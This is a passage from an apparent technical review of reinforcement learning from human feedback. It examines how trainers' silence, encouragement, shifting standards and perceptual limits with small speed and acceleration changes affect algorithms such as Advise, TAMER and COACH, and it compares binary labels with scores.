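Cederborg and colleagues used the labels from the first round to test different interpretations of silence, when a volunteer gave no label. The learner did best when it treated silence as approval. This held even for volunteers told that silence meant disapproval, which could mean that people stay silent when they are content and that instructions don't easily change this.

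Treating silence as approval may have helped simply because the games in the videos were played reasonably well, so the average action was better than a random one. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every action in the videos "good", without any human feedback, the learner did better than when they labelled every action "bad". In recordings of random play, like the first ones in FRESH, treating silence as approval could do harm.

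A learner can instead infer what silence means for each trainer. Loftin and colleagues did this with an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL as similar to Advise, except that it also estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or explicit criticism.

Suppose one trainer praises 50 percent of right actions, criticises 90 percent of wrong ones, and otherwise says nothing. She is then silent after 50 percent of right actions and 10 percent of wrong ones. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, an action she doesn't respond to is five times as likely to be right as wrong, a probability of 0.83. A second trainer praises 90 percent of right actions and criticises 50 percent of wrong ones, so an action she doesn't respond to has only a 0.17 probability of being right. An algorithm that interprets silence the same way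 for both trainers would misinterpret one of them.

The estimates are useful only if these habits stay stable, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite several studies in which people gave less feedback as training went on, but in one of the earliest studies of human trainers, people gave more.

### Encouragement and guidance

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to an object by clicking on the object. All but one participant taught the task successfully.

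Fifteen of the 18 teachers rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. No correct sequence of actions included that situation, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that people were telling her what to pick up next rather than judging what she had just done. The learning algorithm, however, applied each reward to her past actions. If Sophie had just turned to the shelf with the wrong thing in her hands, and someone rewarded the bowl to get her to pick it up, the algorithm counted that as a reward for turning to the shelf.

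An interface that lets people click on objects encourages them to point, so guidance may be rarer with only yes and no buttons. It would also be harder to detect, because a yes that means "go on, take the bowl" looks the same as one that means "well done".

The rewards were also mostly positive, at 69.8 percent on average. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting largely at random. The trainers in the FRESH experiments also saw random behaviour at first, but they mostly criticised it. They were judging recordings, whereas Sophie's trainers were teaching a character who seemed to be trying, and several of them said in interviews that she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people gave up on criticism because Sophie showed no reaction to it.

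The harm from this encouragement depends on how the learner combines the labels. Suppose a kind trainer says yes to 60 percent of bad actions and to all good ones. The agent has tried a bad action 20 times and received 12 yes labels and 8 no labels. It has tried a good action 3 times and received 3 yes labels. The net tallies, yes minus no, are 4 for the bad action and 3 for the good one. With $C = 0.8$, the strict formula in Advise gives the bad action four times the weight of the good one because the agent has tried it more often. TAMER averages the labels, which gives 0.2 for the bad action and 1 for the good one, so it picks the good action.

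Participants in a study by Thomaz and colleagues gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and this ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. They also stopped rewarding particular objects after noticing that it made no difference. The decline in feedback in other studies may therefore depend on how the agent responds as well as on fatigue.

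A designer can make use of these habits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people guide the robot's next action. They report significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, later work in the same kitchen had the agent try to undo its last action after negative feedback. People then criticised more, and the agent did well with less feedback overall. Cederborg and colleagues add that a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use their verdicts to encourage the agent.

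### The same step, praised and punished

Even when trainers judge an agent's past actions, they may not be reporting whether those actions were the best ones. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. Participants saw examples of all three before they started, so they knew what the best behaviour looked like.

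Each participant then watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two walks it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third walk every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that detour.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
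|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group mostly rewarded the step, because it was an improvement for a dog that had previously walked through the green. If people had been reporting whether the step was the best one, all three groups should have punished it. MacGlashan and colleagues take the first group's rewards as support for interpreting a label as an advantage.

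The middle row does not fit that reading either. A dog that has always taken the detour does no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the advantage is zero and the rating should be close to zero. Instead, this group punished the step at least as harshly as the people whose dog had got worse, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that had ignored their criticism twice, as the script required. Or perhaps people compare an action with both the learner's past behaviour and the best they have seen, and praise it only if the improvement is new.

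The set-up may have made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary training. The experimenters told participants in advance that their dog was bad, alright or good, which drew attention to its past, and three short walks gave them little time to settle on a standard. But the direction of the effect is still a problem for any method that stores old labels. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer's expectations may change, yet FRESH retrains its network on all the labels it has ever collected. It therefore keeps treating a yes that meant "better than before" as a claim that the action is best.

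MacGlashan and colleagues also tested advantage-based COACH, which expects such labels, on a small wheeled robot. One of them taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. The trainer deliberately praised improvements and then stopped once the robot had adopted them. Because the trainer had helped design the algorithm, the result is little evidence of what a newcomer would do. Although the robot was physical, it chose among only five commands: forward, backward, turn left, turn right and stay.

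### Criticising or advising

If people often failed to know the best action, they should find it easier to criticise than to advise, because advising requires naming a better action and not just recognising a mistake. Krening and Feigh compared the two with human participants, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi summarise the results. Some conditions used critique in the manner of Griffith and colleagues, and the others used Newtonian Action Advice, in which a person tells the agent what to do. Advice took less training time than critique, produced better agents and left people less frustrated.

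This counts against part of the objection by Gajcin and colleagues. In that task, people apparently knew what the agent should do and were annoyed at having to communicate it through yes and no, so the binary question was a poor way to collect their knowledge. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi link the lower frustration with advice to the agent acting on it immediately, whereas a verdict may have no visible effect until much later.

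The task, however, was a grid world, where useful advice is a direction such as "left", and a person only needs to know where the goal is to give it. There is no reason to expect the same result for a robot arm, where the person would have to specify the torque on each of seven joints. Most people may only be able to say whether the arm's action was the best one.

### Answering when asked, and speaking up

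Most of these studies let people decide when to give a label, but a learner that needs a label for every action would have to request them. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu et al., 2026) includes an experiment on this difference. Forty-eight people at two sites of a German research institute wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted objects at a workbench while a robot brought full crates and took away sorted ones. The analysis excludes four participants who gave no feedback.

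The remaining 44 people answered one question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked.

| | Asked by the system | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

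Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.2 thumbs down per person among those who volunteered their answers and 0.6 among those who had to be asked, even though the second group answered nearly twice as often. After the session, people filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt, and the volunteered answers matched it much better than the requested ones did. There was weaker evidence that the volunteered answers tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the person.

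*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that the robot's worst moments often fell outside the few seconds before a question, so people were judging something harmless by the time they were asked. Two features of the design also help explain the many thumbs up. The question came just as the robot finished a job, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robots also always stopped a metre short of a collision, so the distance was in a sense always "sufficient".

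The questions did not measurably increase people's mental workload. But sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, so nine answers is about one every 100 seconds, far fewer than one per action. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made some 3,000 decisions in that time. The experiment also did not train a robot on the answers, so it is unknown whether five well-timed answers would have trained a better robot than nine badly timed ones.

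Volunteered and requested labels have different weaknesses for a learner. People mostly volunteer labels when something bothers them, so most ordinary actions get none, and the learner must again guess what silence means. Requested labels cover ordinary actions too, but a tired or indifferent person can say yes to all of them. Both groups only had to notice when the robot came too close and didn't need to know its best path.

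### Mistakes that a noise estimate cannot absorb

An algorithm can allow for noise in people's feedback, as Advise does through the constant $C$. This handles a trainer's occasional mistakes, but not a state in which the same trainer is usually wrong.

Suppose the person labels the best action in some state ten times. The table shows the expected number of yes labels minus no labels, and the probability that the action is right, calculated from that difference using the looser formula.

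| How often she is right in this state | Expected tally | Probability with $C = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6 | 0.9998 |
| 60% | +2 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% | −2 | 0.06 |

Advise doesn't need the person to be right 80 percent of the time everywhere. At 60 percent, ten labels still point the right way on average. Below 50 percent, they point the wrong way, and the formula trusts them just as much. If she is right 40 percent of the time, the expected tally is $10 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -2$, and the probability is

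$$\frac{0.8^{-2}}{0.8^{-2} + 0.2^{-2}} = \frac{1}{17} \approx 0.06$$

More feedback makes the result worse. The tally for the best action is negative about 63 percent of the time after ten labels and about 97 percent of the time after a hundred.

A correct estimate of the trainer's overall reliability does not prevent this. Someone who is right 84 percent of the time in nine states out of ten, and 40 percent of the time in the tenth, is right about 80 percent of the time overall. Setting $C$ to 0.8 would match that average but greatly overstate the trainer's reliability in the tenth state. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

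Estimating $C$ separately for each state could fix this, but the learner would need information besides the labels, such as a reward from the environment or a few states where the designer already knows the answer. With $C = 0.4$, the formula would count each label as evidence for its opposite, and a tally of −2 would give the best action a probability of 0.69. But the learner can't infer that $C$ is 0.4 from the labels alone. Four yes labels and six no labels are equally likely from a person who is right 40 percent of the time about a good action and from one who is right 60 percent of the time about a bad action.

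If the person approves of a worse action as often as she rejects the best one, Advise gives the worse action a probability of 0.94. Even with a good reward, the agent's own experience then has to favour the best action by more than 16 to 1 before Advise ranks it higher.

People with ordinary knowledge of the task can produce such a state. In the experiment with the virtual dog, at least half of the trainers whose dog had been bad rewarded the first step of the detour, and the median rating was +24. If a reward is taken to mean that the action was the best one, at least half of these trainers' labels were wrong, even though the trainers had seen the shortest path only minutes earlier. If six of ten such labels were positive, Advise would assign a probability of 0.94 to the detour being right. If Advise assumed more random slips, its probability for the detour would still rise with more such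 labels, only more slowly. Interpreting the labels correctly would require knowing what each trainer was comparing the step with.

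## Can people see a small change in speed?

Gajcin and colleagues' example of a small change in an autonomous vehicle's speed involves a claim about perception. Psychologists and car engineers have made many relevant measurements.

Researchers usually show people two speeds, ask which is faster, and vary the difference between them. The just-noticeable difference is the difference at which people answer correctly at some chosen rate, often 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. Dividing it by the starting speed gives the Weber fraction. According to Weber's law, which holds roughly for many senses, this fraction stays the same as the starting value grows.

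### Seeing that one speed is higher than another

Under good laboratory conditions, people can see quite small changes in speed. *The detection of motion in the peripheral visual field* (1984) reports a Weber fraction (the smallest detectable change as a share of the original speed) of about 6 percent at the best speeds, both at the centre of gaze and towards the edge of vision. At the centre, the best speeds start at 5 degrees of visual angle per second (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees). The often-used figure of 5 percent is therefore slightly too low.

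Other conditions give much larger figures. Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020), in *How does the human visual system compare the speeds*, tested 19 people with two patches of moving dots, shown too briefly for the eyes to move from one to the other. One patch had to move about 1.4 times as fast as the other before people were right 79 percent of the time. In separate experiments with five highly trained observers, the computer sometimes left out one of the patches, and the observers had to judge the remaining one as if the other were there. Their thresholds rose sharply. Because the speeds varied from trial to trial, a single patch gave them little information. A trainer who sees one action with nothing to compare it to is in a similar position.

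A gradual change in speed is harder to see than a difference between two steady speeds. *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth* cites earlier estimates of how much an object's speed must change before people can see that it is accelerating. The estimates range from a 25 percent increase to a tripling, probably in part because the studies used different tasks.

People are also poor at noticing changes in their own speed by sight alone. In *Detecting Changes in One's Own Velocity from the Optic Flow*, Monen and Brenner simulated forward motion over a flat surface and asked people to respond as fast as possible when the motion suddenly sped up. At realistic speeds, the speed had to increase by about 50 percent for people to respond within half a second. The time limit makes the test hard, but a trainer who labels actions as they happen also has limited time to respond.

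### A hundred small steps

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. A program controls it ten times a second, and each action adds 0.1 metres per second. Each step changes the speed by at most 0.33 percent. If people notice a change of 5 percent, no single step looks wrong, and the difference from the original speed becomes noticeable only after 15 steps, at 31.5 metres per second. The sequence as a whole is clearly wrong, because after ten seconds the car is doing 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres per hour. Its kinetic energy is then $(40/30)^2 \approx 1.78$ times as high, and if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 114 metres to stop instead of 64.

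The 15 steps assume that the trainer can compare the current speed with the original one as well as people compare two speeds in a laboratory. The other measurements give longer delays:

| What the viewer has to do | Change needed | Steps before the car reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two speeds under the best conditions | 6% | 18 |
| See that an object is gradually speeding up, lowest estimate | 25% | 75 |
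| Compare two briefly shown speeds | about 40% | 120 |
| See that an object is gradually speeding up, highest estimate | threefold | 600 |

Only the first two fall within the ten seconds. The experiments used dots and simple objects rather than motorways, so the step counts are illustrations. They still show how much it matters whether the trainer can compare the new speed with the original.

People are not completely blind to smaller differences. If their answers follow the S-shaped curve that researchers commonly fit to such data, the probability of correctly saying which of two speeds is higher is

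$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{-d/J}}$$

where $d$ is the difference and $J$ is the just-noticeable difference at 75 percent correct. For a step of 0.33 percent and a threshold of 5 percent, $p$ is 0.518. A majority vote would need about 2,000 such answers to be right 95 percent of the time. That is far too many for one step in one state, though a learner that generalises across similar steps could pool them.

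### Knowing how fast the car is going

A trainer can sometimes label a step correctly without seeing the change in speed. Suppose the speed limit is 120 kilometres per hour, or 33.3 metres per second. The last 67 of the 100 steps leave the car above the limit, and each is wrong on its own because a car that is already too fast should not accelerate. The trainer only has to know that the car is too fast and is not slowing down. The example therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to, provided that people can judge a car's speed.

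Wu, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective*, showed 30 people 192 five-second clips filmed from cars moving at 5 to 65 miles per hour. Participants typed in their estimate of the speed or set it on a slider. The 13 who had never driven guessed 6.2 miles per hour too low on average, while those with driving experience guessed 1.2 too high. But the experienced drivers underestimated the speed in the two fastest groups of clips, 45 miles per hour and above. *The influence of freeway curve characteristics on drivers’ speed perception accuracy* likewise found, in a simulator and on real roads, that drivers underestimate high speeds.

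An underestimate of 6.2 miles per hour is about 2.8 metres per second. A trainer with this error would start objecting to the accelerating car 28 steps late, approving 28 of the 67 bad steps. She might object even later, since the error grew with speed among people who had never driven. The reported errors are averages that include both overestimates and underestimates, so they are little guide to how far off a single guess was.

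People judged speed less accurately from life-size video. They guessed 4.6 miles per hour too low when the clips filled the same field of view as the real scene, but the average error was 0.8 miles per hour when the picture was 38 percent of that size. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because people are more used to watching small videos than life-size ones.

Traffic can also distort impressions of speed. Ju and Wallraven (2023), in *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, had 78 people watch seven two-minute videos from the Nürburgring race track with the speedometer covered. Participants used a joystick to rate risk continuously, then did the same for speed in a second round. At the end, 35 of them said the fastest car was one that ranked fifth in average speed and sixth in top speed but had overtaken the most cars. People tended to overestimate speed when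 the car overtook on bends and to underestimate it on straights when the car ahead was pulling away. A trainer who relied on such impressions and meant to discourage high speed could teach an agent to avoid overtaking.

### Feeling the acceleration

A trainer inside the car also gets information from the balance organs of the inner ear, which respond to acceleration. Nash, Cole and Bigler (2016) conclude in *A review of human sensory dynamics for application to models* that vision, by contrast, is better described as sensing velocity.

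Engineers have measured how small a difference in acceleration people can feel, because they want to know whether customers will notice a change to an engine. In *Can you feel the difference?*, Müller, Hajek and colleagues (2013) tested 16 people in a real car whose acceleration could be changed within seconds, and found a threshold of about 0.1 metres per second squared. In *Using a dynamic driving simulator for perception-based powertrain development*, Baumgartner, Ronellenfitsch and colleagues (2017) tested 31 people in a moving simulator. The smallest difference they could detect was 4.25 percent in the level of acceleration and 13.89 percent in how quickly it built up.

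In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) question the method of the real-car study. That study made the difference smaller after each correct answer and larger by the same amount after each wrong one. This procedure settles at the difference where people answer correctly half the time, which they could do by guessing. The threshold of 0.1 may therefore not be a difference that people reliably feel, although it is close to the simulator results.

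In their own study, ten professional truck testers sat in a cabin that could tilt and slide along a long track, and nine finished. Each trial consisted of two full-throttle starts of about three seconds, the first reaching an acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared and the second slightly more or less. The driver then said whether the second was stronger or weaker. The average just-noticeable difference was 5.4 percent, and individual drivers ranged from 1.7 to 8.6 percent. The smallest difference tested was 4 percent, so the figures below that are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

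Lilljebjörn and colleagues also report earlier simulator results from Naseri and Grant, from a second study by Baumgartner's group, and from Menig. The percentages here are the difference divided by the acceleration.

| Study | Acceleration (m/s²) | Just-noticeable difference (m/s²) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner's second study | 0.35 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Naseri and Grant | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
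| Baumgartner's second study | 1.38 | 0.059 | 4% |
| Lilljebjörn and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.076 | 5% |
| Menig | 1.45 | 0.071 | 5% |
| Naseri and Grant | 2.0 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Menig | 4.3 | 0.132 | 3% |

People need a larger absolute difference to notice a change when the acceleration is stronger. Kang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring acceleration perception with real-world, in-car data on a cable-robot simulator*, found the same pattern when they replayed recordings from real cars. For very gentle accelerations, the difference people need is a larger percentage of the acceleration.

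By these measurements, a passenger could easily tell an acceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared from one of 1.8. The threshold near 1.3 would be 0.06 to 0.07, and the difference of 0.5 is at least seven times that. Distraction would narrow this margin. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds were about 1.6 times as high when people were controlling the motion themselves, and up to four times as high for some people in one experiment. Even if the threshold were four times as high, it would be below 0.3, which is still less than the difference of 0.5.

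But the truck testers felt each acceleration for about three seconds, which is 30 actions for a program that acts ten times a second. Their thresholds apply to steady acceleration, and nobody in these studies judged just a tenth of a second of it. If the car accelerated at 1.3 in one step and 1.8 in the next, a passenger might feel only a slight roughness.

The truck testers also had a consistent bias toward the second of two starts. It had to be 1.9 percent weaker than the first to feel equally strong, perhaps because the impression of the first had begun to fade. On the fitted curve, a person with the average bias and threshold would call the second of two identical starts stronger about 60 percent of the time. A trainer who compares what the car is doing now with what it did a moment ago always judges the present second. If she has the same bias, more labels will not average it out, and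 it would be larger than many of the differences she needs to detect.

### Too small, too quick, or too early to tell

A trainer may be unable to label one small change in speed correctly for three reasons. The change may be too small to see, it may be over before she can answer, and whether it was good may depend on what the car does next.

How long people take to answer depends on how hard the question is. In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, people judged moving dots on displays designed to be difficult. Their fastest answers took about half a second, the median was about one second, and one answer in twenty took three seconds or more. The car in the example carries out 5, 10 and 30 actions in those times. The delay does little harm while the car accelerates steadily, because a label applied to the wrong step is still applied to an identical action. It does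 more harm when the car alternates between braking and accelerating, because a "no" meant for accelerating may be applied to braking.

The third obstacle is that the trainer can't judge a small increase in speed without knowing what the agent will do next, and perfect eyesight and unlimited time wouldn't change that. Speeding up from 30.0 to 30.1 metres per second is harmless if the car levels off at 31, but if the car is going to continue to 40, the same step is the first of a hundred towards a dangerous speed. Even then, holding the speed for that one step would only delay the danger by a tenth of a second, so the trainer's objection is to the policy that will keep choosing to speed up.

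Designers can help the trainer in several ways, but each of these removes at most one of the obstacles:

| Help for the trainer | Too small to see | Too quick to answer | Depends on what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed playback | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| Numeric display of the speed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Seat in the moving car | Removed if the acceleration lasts long enough to feel | Remains | Remains |

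Slowing a recording gives the trainer more time but does not increase the percentage difference between two speeds. At a tenth of the normal playback speed, speeds of 30.0 and 30.1 become 3.00 and 3.01, which still differ by 0.33 percent. Slow playback can even make the difference harder to see, because people compare slow movements less precisely. An object that crosses the screen at 20 degrees per second is in the range where people judge speed best, but slowing it to 2 degrees per second puts it below that range.

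A numeric display shows even the smallest change and lets the trainer compare the car's speed with a limit. But the last digit changes ten times a second, so she also needs a pause button, and she has to decide which changes matter. Gajcin and colleagues give an example of a rule that a user could use to object to frequent speed changes. It counts the steps on which the speed differs from the step before. Applied to the exact speeds in the example, it would count all 100 steps, including those where nobody watching could have seen a change.

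A trainer riding in the car can feel an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared long before she could see its effect on the speed. However, she cannot pause the car, and she may not want to ride in it at 40 metres per second. Riding in the car also helps little once it stops accelerating, because the inner ear does not detect a constant speed.

A paused recording with a numeric display removes the first two obstacles. The designer could address the third by letting the recording continue before asking for the label, so that the trainer sees what happened next. But she would then be judging everything the car did in the meantime, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

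### Actions that the screen does not show

A video of a car shows where the car is at each moment but not what the program told it to do, so the viewer has to infer the action by comparing one image with the next. This works well when the commands are few and distinct. If the car was in the right lane and is now crossing into the left one, the command must have been "lane left".

With continuous actions, the comparison fails even if the viewer is very good at it. The average acceleration over a step is the change in speed divided by the time it took. Suppose she can tell the speed to within 5 percent, which is 1.5 metres per second for a car doing 30. If one of the two speeds is off by that much, her estimate of the acceleration over a tenth of a second is off by

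$$\frac{1.5}{0.1} = 15 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

The driving simulator highway-env allows accelerations from −5 to +5 m/s², so the error in a viewer's estimate of acceleration is larger than the entire range. Over ten seconds, the same error in speed would shift the estimate by only 0.15 m/s².

The same movement can also come from different actions. A car may gain speed because the program pressed the accelerator or because the road slopes downhill. The problem is worse for a robot arm, because the viewer sees the hand move while the program controls the torque at seven joints, and several combinations of torques may produce nearly the same movement. She may approve of the movement without knowing which torques produced it, so her yes is not a judgement of those torques, even if an algorithm records it as one.

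The interface can display the action itself, for example as an arrow or a row of numbers. Metz and colleagues describe a trade-off in showing people what an agent is doing, because an accurate account has to be simplified before people can understand it, and simplifying it loses detail. Two numbers for acceleration and steering are easy to read when the recording stops, but seven torques, though just as exact, mean nothing to most people. Metz and colleagues also call matching feedback to actions a challenge in itself, and suggest that collecting several kinds of feedback can help.

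### Which speed is better

In the threshold experiments, people said which of two speeds or accelerations was higher, and the experimenter knew the correct answer, while a trainer has to say whether an action was good. She needs to perceive the difference between two actions only if she compares them by watching, and perceiving it is never enough to judge whether an action was good. Missing the difference doesn't always matter, because actions close to the best one often have nearly the same value.

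In all seven Nürburgring videos, people's continuous ratings of risk peaked in a bend, as the car closed on another car ahead, while their ratings of speed peaked on a straight. A trainer who said no whenever driving felt dangerous would therefore often say no when the car was going relatively slowly. She might be right to do so, but we could not predict her labels from her ability to perceive speed.

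Preferences about acceleration may also depend on more than its level. *Toward better drivability* (Kim and Yang, 2024) ranked acceleration profiles for electric vehicles by how much drivers liked them, then compared the ranking with features such as the maximum jerk (the fastest change in acceleration) and the time the car took to reach it. Two profiles with the same top acceleration can differ in both features.

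In a second experiment, Lilljebjörn and colleagues asked the truck testers, who were experts in how a vehicle should feel, to compare three ways of moving the simulator cabin during the same start. On average, they rated the first setting better than the second by 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and the second better than the third by 0.8. But they rated the first better than the third by only 0.2, when the other two results would suggest a clear preference. Four of the nine experts preferred the first setting to the third, four preferred the third, and one rated them the same. Lilljebjörn and colleagues suggest that the small number of participants may explain the inconsistency. Judging by their comments, the experts also seem to have had different tastes. Some valued the first setting's strong, distinct acceleration, while one found the third more realistic because its greater tilt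 felt like a tractor with a soft cab suspension.

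## Scores, directions and corrections in place of yes or no

A trainer who cannot say whether 1.3 metres per second squared was the right acceleration may still know that it was nearly right, that it should have been higher, or what she would have done herself. Each of these answers concerns a single action, so experiments that collect them can help show whether people struggle to judge single actions or only to answer the yes-or-no question.

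### Eleven scores against two labels

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared binary feedback with scores most directly, in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a robot arm that had to press a green button. Half of them clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a whole number from 0 to 10. Each three-second clip showed one of the arm's five moves (left, right, forward, backward or down), which were about 4 to 5 centimetres each. Yu and colleagues showed the same 100 clips twice, without telling the participants, to check how often people agreed with themselves.

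| Answers compared | Agreement with oneself | Agreement if all answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Scores, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores at most 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores at most 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are as consistent as binary labels if small mismatches are allowed. They allow two points either way, which is generous because it covers up to five of the eleven scores. But random scores would pass this test less often than random yes-or-no answers, so the people who gave scores were probably no less consistent.

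The binary figure also helps estimate the constant $C$ in Advise. If a person's slips are random and she agrees with herself 76.3 percent of the time, she gives her considered answer about 86 percent of the time, because $0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$. Her accuracy may be lower, since mistakes she makes consistently don't reduce her agreement with herself.

Scoring took only slightly longer than giving yes-or-no feedback. The whole session lasted 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with yes-or-no answers. Yu and colleagues also compared both kinds of feedback with the advantages and action values of a trained policy, and found no significant difference in how well the two kinds matched those values.

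They then trained one TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents that learned from the raw scores, shifted so that 5 became 0, earned about 0.9 points less on average than those that learned from binary labels. Agents that learned from scores processed by a program called STEADY earned 4.2 points more than those that learned from binary labels.

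STEADY sorts each person's scores into good and bad groups, so a 6 can count as praise from one person and criticism from another. It sorts the first 20 scores by whether they are above average, then puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. It also gives each good or bad label a weight, which should be larger for a score far from the opposite group.

A personal dividing line cannot fully explain the improvement, because Yu and colleagues also split the scores at the average of the person's last 20, and this did worse than binary labels. They did not test STEADY's labels without the weights, so we don't know how much the strength of people's opinions contributed. The published formula for the weights also looks odd and may contain a misprint. Suppose a person's good scores form a bell curve around 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and her bad scores centre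 on 3. The formula gives a 9 a weight of 1.75, a 7 a weight of 0.75 and a 6 a weight of 0.91, so a hesitant 6 counts for more than a 7.

### What a finer scale cannot add

In the button task, anyone could see which way the arm had moved, so the experiment doesn't show whether a scale helps someone who cannot see the difference between two actions. We can get a tentative answer from the earlier model of yes-or-no labels, in which a person says yes if her blurred impression of an action's value reaches her standard. Suppose she instead reports the impression itself, on a scale as fine as she likes.

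| Error in acceleration (m/s²) | Yes-or-no labels needed on each action | Scores needed on each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

Even a perfect scale only about halves the number of answers needed compared with yes or no. Halving a small error still takes 16 times as many answers, because people base the score on the same imprecise impression as a yes or no.

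Scores help far more when the person's standard for saying yes is badly placed. Suppose she is so lenient that she says yes to anything within 3 units of the best value, instead of 1. Detecting an error of 0.5 then takes about 4,400 yes-or-no labels on each action, but still only 90 scores. Sheidlower and colleagues' experiments with a two-legged walker had roughly this problem, because the simulated teacher said yes to nearly everything once the walker walked steadily. A teacher giving scores could have continued to rate some gaits above others.

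### Rating with the mouse

People can also score an agent continuously. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 adults with no training in the tasks to watch an agent and rate it by moving the mouse over a window. The program shifted each rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then added it to the game's own reward. Each person guided the agent for ten minutes per game. The games were a version of Bowling with continuous controls, a search for treasure in a maze, and a chase through a maze.

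In the two maze games, the GUIDE agents succeeded up to 40 percentage points more often than agents trained with a continuous-action version of Deep TAMER, which collected separate positive and negative labels. In Bowling, the methods performed about equally well. But the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the person, while the GUIDE agents also received the game's reward and used a different learning algorithm. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the scale alone.

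The maze games did not require fine judgements either, because a trainer only had to see whether the agent was heading somewhere sensible. Each action was a point in the maze to head for, and a built-in planner steered the agent there.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their participants six short cognitive tests. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The two tests that involved mentally fitting or rotating shapes were the best predictors of agent performance. Differences between trainers affected the results even though nobody had to know how to operate the agent.

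After ten minutes, a neural network that had learned to predict each person's ratings from the state and the action took over, and the agent trained on its predictions for another ten minutes. Such a network can label far more actions than a person can, but it learns about the task only from that person's ratings. If the person couldn't tell two actions apart, the ratings contain no consistent difference for the network to learn. Zhang and colleagues examined the network's predictions on new trajectories. The predictions looked sensible, but this check doesn't measure how much they improved the agents.

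### Scores on a steering wheel

Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, applied scores to a continuous control, the steering angle of a simulated car. A person drives, sometimes badly on purpose, and a critic scores every action from −1 to +1. Beck and colleagues chose scores because the correct steering angle is hard to name. Someone who labels a recording, or turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, gets no feel for how far to turn the wheel. This supports the objection by Gajcin and colleagues when people have to name the best action, but Beck and colleagues still expected people to be able to score an action they saw.

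The learner predicts an angle $\hat\theta$ for each state and compares it with the angle $\theta$ that the driver chose, which has the score $f$. One loss that Beck and colleagues consider is

$$f\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^2$$

A positive score pulls the prediction towards the driver's angle and a negative one pushes it away. If one state has several scored angles, the best prediction is their average weighted by the scores, provided that the scores add up to more than zero. Suppose the critic gives +0.8 to steering 2 degrees to the right and −0.3 to steering 6 degrees to the right. The best prediction is then

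$$\frac{0.8 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 6}{0.8 - 0.3} = -0.4$$

or 0.4 degrees to the left, which the critic never saw. If the second score had been −0.9, the sum would be negative and the loss would have no minimum. The car would steer as far from 6 degrees as it could.

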